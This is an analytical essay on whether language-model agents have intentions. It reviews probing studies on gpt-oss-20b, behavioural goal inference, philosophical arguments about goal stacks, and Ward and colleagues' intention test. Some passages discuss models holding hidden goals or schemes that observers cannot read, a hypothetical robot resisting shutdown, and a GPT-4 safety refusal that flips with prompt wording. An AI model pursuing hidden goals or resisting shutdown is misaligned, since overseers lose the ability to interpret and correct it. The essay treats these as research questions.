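Researchers can look for an agent's goals in the network's internal activity instead of relying on what the agent writes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b as it moved through grids with walls. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's hidden states. One probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid, with about 70% of the squares correct, and on average placed the agent and the goal less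 than two squares from their true positions.

The maps help distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is mistaken about its surroundings. An agent that walks away from its goal may still be trying to reach it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe reconstructed. Some of these matches could be chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Errors in the maps might also come from the probe rather than the model.

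Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. At best, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to be a useful account of the agent's plan.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward it. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the agent collected it about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A written record containing only "reach the goal square" would not show that the key influenced the agent's moves.

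A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to choose. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced hidden states with those from altered grids. This changed the agent's choices only when they edited every layer of the network at once, at particular points in the text. Okcu and colleagues found that a probe could predict how settled a decision was, but editing the hidden states at the same place gave little control over the decision. Pushing the hidden states toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Editing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The failed edits don't prove that the model ignored the information, because other edits might have worked.

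### Inferring goals from behaviour

An observer who can't see an agent's plan or its internal activity can still try to infer its intentions from what it does. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe a method for this. The observer first chooses simple terms to describe each situation, such as whether the soup in a cooking game is ready. The method then estimates two probabilities from recorded behaviour:

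$$P(a \mid s) \quad \text{and} \quad P(s' \mid a, s)$$

The first is how likely the agent is to take action $a$ in situation $s$. The second is how likely that action is to lead to situation $s'$. Together they form a graph of the actions the agent tends to take and the situations those actions tend to lead to.

The observer then proposes a goal the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent seems to intend it in each situation. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the method treats the agent as committed to that goal. The observer can then use the graph to explain what the agent wants, how it is likely to get it, and why an action helps. A higher threshold makes these explanations more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

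This method works without cooperation from the agent or its developer, but it can test only the desires the observer thinks of. If much of the behaviour seems to serve no goal, the observer can propose other desires and try again.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, estimates the values that best explain an agent's choices. Okcu and colleagues used it to estimate how much their model valued each position in the grid, based on its moves and hidden states. For positions they had not used to fit the estimates, the method correctly predicted 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. The estimated values therefore explained only part of the model's behaviour, even in a small grid with four possible moves.

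Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. An agent that keeps booking the cheapest hotel may be trying to save money, or it may be choosing the first result on a website that lists the cheapest hotels first. Reversing the order of the results could show which explanation is right, but watching more bookings in the original order would not.

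## Does a written goal amount to an intention?

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the best-developed case that a written goal can amount to an intention. They argue that an agent's program makes its stored sentences work like beliefs, desires and plans. A plan that an agent has settled on is an intention in Bratman's sense, so if they are right, the hotel agent could have an intention stored in a file.

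### The argument from architecture

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language-model agents. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. Its program records what it observes and has GPT-3.5 write a plan for the day, which can change as things happen. One agent started with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

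The argument has five steps:

1. The agent stores its goals, observations and plans as sentences in ordinary language.
2. The program determines how the model uses each sentence. It supplies the goals and observations when the model writes a plan, and the plan then shapes what the agent does.
3. Sentences used in this way have the same roles as a person's desires, beliefs and plans.
4. An observer can therefore find out what the agent wants and plans by reading them.
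5. A designer can also give the agent a goal by writing it down, which makes the agent easier to align with what people want.

The last step matters because training can teach an agent the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a designer can tell a language-model agent to stack the bricks, and the model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

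They illustrate the possible benefit with an earlier estimate that, if someone develops advanced AI, there is about a 10% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results. Under their assumptions, the chance falls to between 0.05% and 1.9%. These figures would follow if the argument were right, but they aren't evidence for it.

The safety argument requires only that the agent behave as if it had beliefs and desires, not that it have a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, go further and argue that most philosophical theories of belief and desire would count these agents as having both. On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and the party organiser seems to fit. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires had to be internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour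 and broadly follow common-sense psychology. A few theories give a different answer; if desire requires a capacity to feel pleasure, for example, an agent without conscious experience can't have desires.

Fodor's requirement that the states cause behaviour is the hardest for a goal stack to meet. The scaffold's code can guarantee that the model receives a goal, but not that the model acts on it. In most of Oota and colleagues' tests, agents followed fewer than half of the plans they had written.

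### What if the file means the opposite?

In an online discussion of the safety paper, one reader imagined a scaffold that reverses every task before storing it and reverses it again before use. The hotel agent's file would contain "Do not book a hotel", and the agent would book one. The two philosophers replied that anyone who examined the scaffold would discover the reversal and could translate the file. They claim only that one can learn from each agent's architecture how to interpret its stored sentences, which may not have their ordinary meaning.

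This is a good reply when ordinary code does the reversing. But the model also interprets the goal, and nobody can read its interpretation from the scaffold. If it treats "choose the best hotel" as "choose the first acceptable hotel", the code will look the same. An observer would have to experiment, for example by changing the stored goal and watching what the agent does.

A model might also have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a model whose plan for a party secretly serves some other purpose. They think this is unlikely because the model isn't told that its answers control an agent. The model also doesn't permanently learn anything while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

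Both reasons are weaker for today's agents. Codex and Claude Code give the model tools and instructions for using them, so it has plenty of evidence that its output leads to actions. Another reader pointed out that a model doesn't need to store a scheme if it would come up with the same one each time it read a similar prompt. An observer therefore can't rule out hidden goals just by reading the stored ones, though this doesn't show that models have hidden goals.

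### Statelessness and small changes of wording

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents", argue that these agents lack the stability that agency requires. An observer should be able to tell where an agent begins and ends, recognise it as the same agent later, and describe its goals without contradiction. They identify four features of language models that make this difficult:

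- The model keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- The same prompt can produce different answers.
- A small change of wording can produce a very different answer.
- The model receives everything as text, which may leave out or distort information about the world.

In their view, a memory file doesn't solve these problems, because it is "just another form of context". The agent seems to persist only as long as the scaffold keeps supplying the right text.

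The model keeps nothing between calls, but that is not a strong objection by itself. An AgentSpeak interpreter also stores the agent's intentions in a separate data structure, while its own rules stay the same. Perrier and Bennett accept that a corporation can persist because of stable legal practices, so they can't reject an agent merely because something outside the model preserves its goals.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. An AgentSpeak interpreter follows the same rules whatever name a programmer gives a goal. A language model might handle "find a hotel near the venue" differently from "identify nearby accommodation". Perrier and Bennett say that how much this matters is largely an empirical question, and they propose measuring agents' stability before and after deployment. They expect scaffolds to reduce the instability but not remove it, because it comes from the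 same flexibility that makes language models useful.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a different agent, so a model could want to win at chess in one conversation and care only about poetry in another. This would be enough for the hotel agent, whose intention has to last only until it has booked the room. The second is that all the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. That would be a problem for anyone relying on the goal stack, because it would omit the agent's most important goal.

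A written goal doesn't settle whether an agent has an intention. Coding agents often write a plan and follow it, which looks like acting on an intention. But the user supplies the goal, and training, standing instructions and the user's messages may all influence the agent without any clear order of priority.

### Is there an agent to have the intention?

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that language-model systems are not yet agents, because people still prescribe what these systems do and learn. They require an agent's actions and goals to depend on its surroundings, on what it can do, and on what it has learned as an individual. It must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. They make an exception for the Smallville agents, which they think could count as genuine agents inside their simulation.

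The hotel agent meets part of this standard. Nobody told it to find the venue's address, so it developed that goal while pursuing another. But if it starts every booking with an empty memory, it has no individual history to influence its goals. An agent that remembers earlier tasks, such as Hippocam, comes closer.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) sets a higher standard because it is about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that a model's outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons", and that picking words at random from a probability distribution is not making a choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence of genuine agency. It points out that even on a theory that allows a model's words to refer to things in the world, the model might not intend anything by them. So the written goal "find the venue's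 address" could refer to a real venue without being anyone's intention.

If Keshet is right, it makes no sense to blame the hotel agent for breaking a promise. Its stored goals could still organise its behaviour as Bratman's theory describes, which is what a designer needs from them.

### Intention as what makes a difference to a choice

Another approach doesn't use what the agent has written down. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it did. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start it, so he doesn't intend to destroy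 the car.

This is what Anscombe calls a further intention, the purpose for which someone acts, and not an intention for the future. Leaving out a refinement for chance events, the main condition is:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi}\Big]
$$

Here $\pi$ is the way the agent acts, $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative it could have chosen, and $U$ measures what it values. The subscript $Y_\pi$ means that a set of outcomes $Y$ turns out as it would have under $\pi$. The agent intends those outcomes if guaranteeing them makes the alternative at least as good as $\pi$, and if no smaller set would be enough. The second condition excludes side effects. It also allows for an agent with several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself.

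Researchers usually can't measure what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4 after telling it to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. They ran only a few demonstrations, and newer models have long since replaced the one they tested.

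The test results can conflict with the goal stack. Suppose only two hotels have rooms. The Harbour Hotel is near the venue and gives the user loyalty points. The Station Hotel is cheaper but a bus ride away, and it gives no points. The agent's stack contains "choose a hotel within walking distance" but nothing about points. The table shows what might happen if researchers repeated the booking with one fact changed.

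| Change | What the user now gets at either hotel | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A room | Harbour Hotel |
| The Station Hotel is next to the venue | A room and a short walk | Harbour Hotel |
| The Station Hotel gives the same points | A room and the points | Station Hotel |

According to the goal stack, the agent chose the Harbour Hotel to be within walking distance. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, it chose the hotel to earn the points, because guaranteeing the points removed its reason for choosing that hotel and guaranteeing a short walk did not. The second explanation is more useful to the user because it predicts that the agent will ignore the distance limit when a distant hotel offers points.

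Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the sentence on the stack wasn't a plan, because it never worked as one in this agent. That would bring the two accounts closer. But the scaffold stored the goal and gave it to the model in the usual way, so inspecting the architecture alone would not have revealed the problem.

The behavioural test can also find goals that nobody wrote down. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before it has finished. It intends to stay on because it can't get the coffee otherwise, even if its record contains only "fetch the coffee".

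However, the test is sensitive to wording. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 originally translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. For the hotel agent, it would be safer to change the facts on the hotels' websites than to add a sentence to the prompt. It would also be safer to check that irrelevant changes don't affect its choice.

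The test also assumes that the agent is competent. If the hotel agent keeps searching after the user has a room, it may never have intended to get them one, or it may have failed to notice the confirmation.

### Bratman's three roles

Other researchers look for intentions inside the network. The PhilPeople profile page *Iwan Williams* summarises a paper in which Williams compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties of intentions. Williams finds many similarities to human intentions and some important differences. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general method of taking a possible intention and checking whether it does what intentions do.

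In Bratman's theory, an intention raises problems for the agent to solve, rules out incompatible options and guides action. A goal written in a goal stack does none of this alone, but the written goal, scaffold and model together might.

**Raising problems.** The scaffold enforces part of this role by bringing the goal back to the model until something closes it. In Hippocam, Janus reviews the stack before every call to the main agent, and Codex can start another round of work while its goal is still open. The model still has to work out what the goal requires. Suppose "reserve a room" is on the stack and the agent knows the hotel will release its last room at midnight. If the agent spends the evening reading about restaurants, the goal isn't raising the problem it should. An agent that tries to reserve the room and fails has at least recognised the problem.

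**Ruling out options.** Whether a written goal rules out conflicting options depends mainly on the model. Hippocam's scaffold rejects impossible changes to the stack, but it doesn't test whether a new option fits the agent's plans. Researchers could test this role by showing an agent with a limit of 180 euros a night an attractive hotel at 240 euros. If the agent spends ten steps comparing that hotel with the others, the limit isn't working as a filter. Having the scaffold block payments above 180 euros would prevent the purchase but not the wasted deliberation. Researchers would also have to check that the agent responds when the conference moves online, since an agent that ignored all new information would pass the first test.

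In most designs, whether a stored goal guides action also depends on the model, although a scaffold can enforce the order of the work by assigning one subgoal at a time, as Oota and colleagues' scaffold does. Researchers could test the goal's influence by changing only the stored goal, from "near the venue" to "near the airport". If the agent keeps searching near the venue, it is following the user's original request or its own habits rather than the stack. Li and colleagues' plan swaps show that a written plan can guide the next step, but Mehta and Datta's mixed results leave it unclear whether the plan still guides later steps. A better test would change the goal early in a long booking and compare the agent's actions dozens of steps later.
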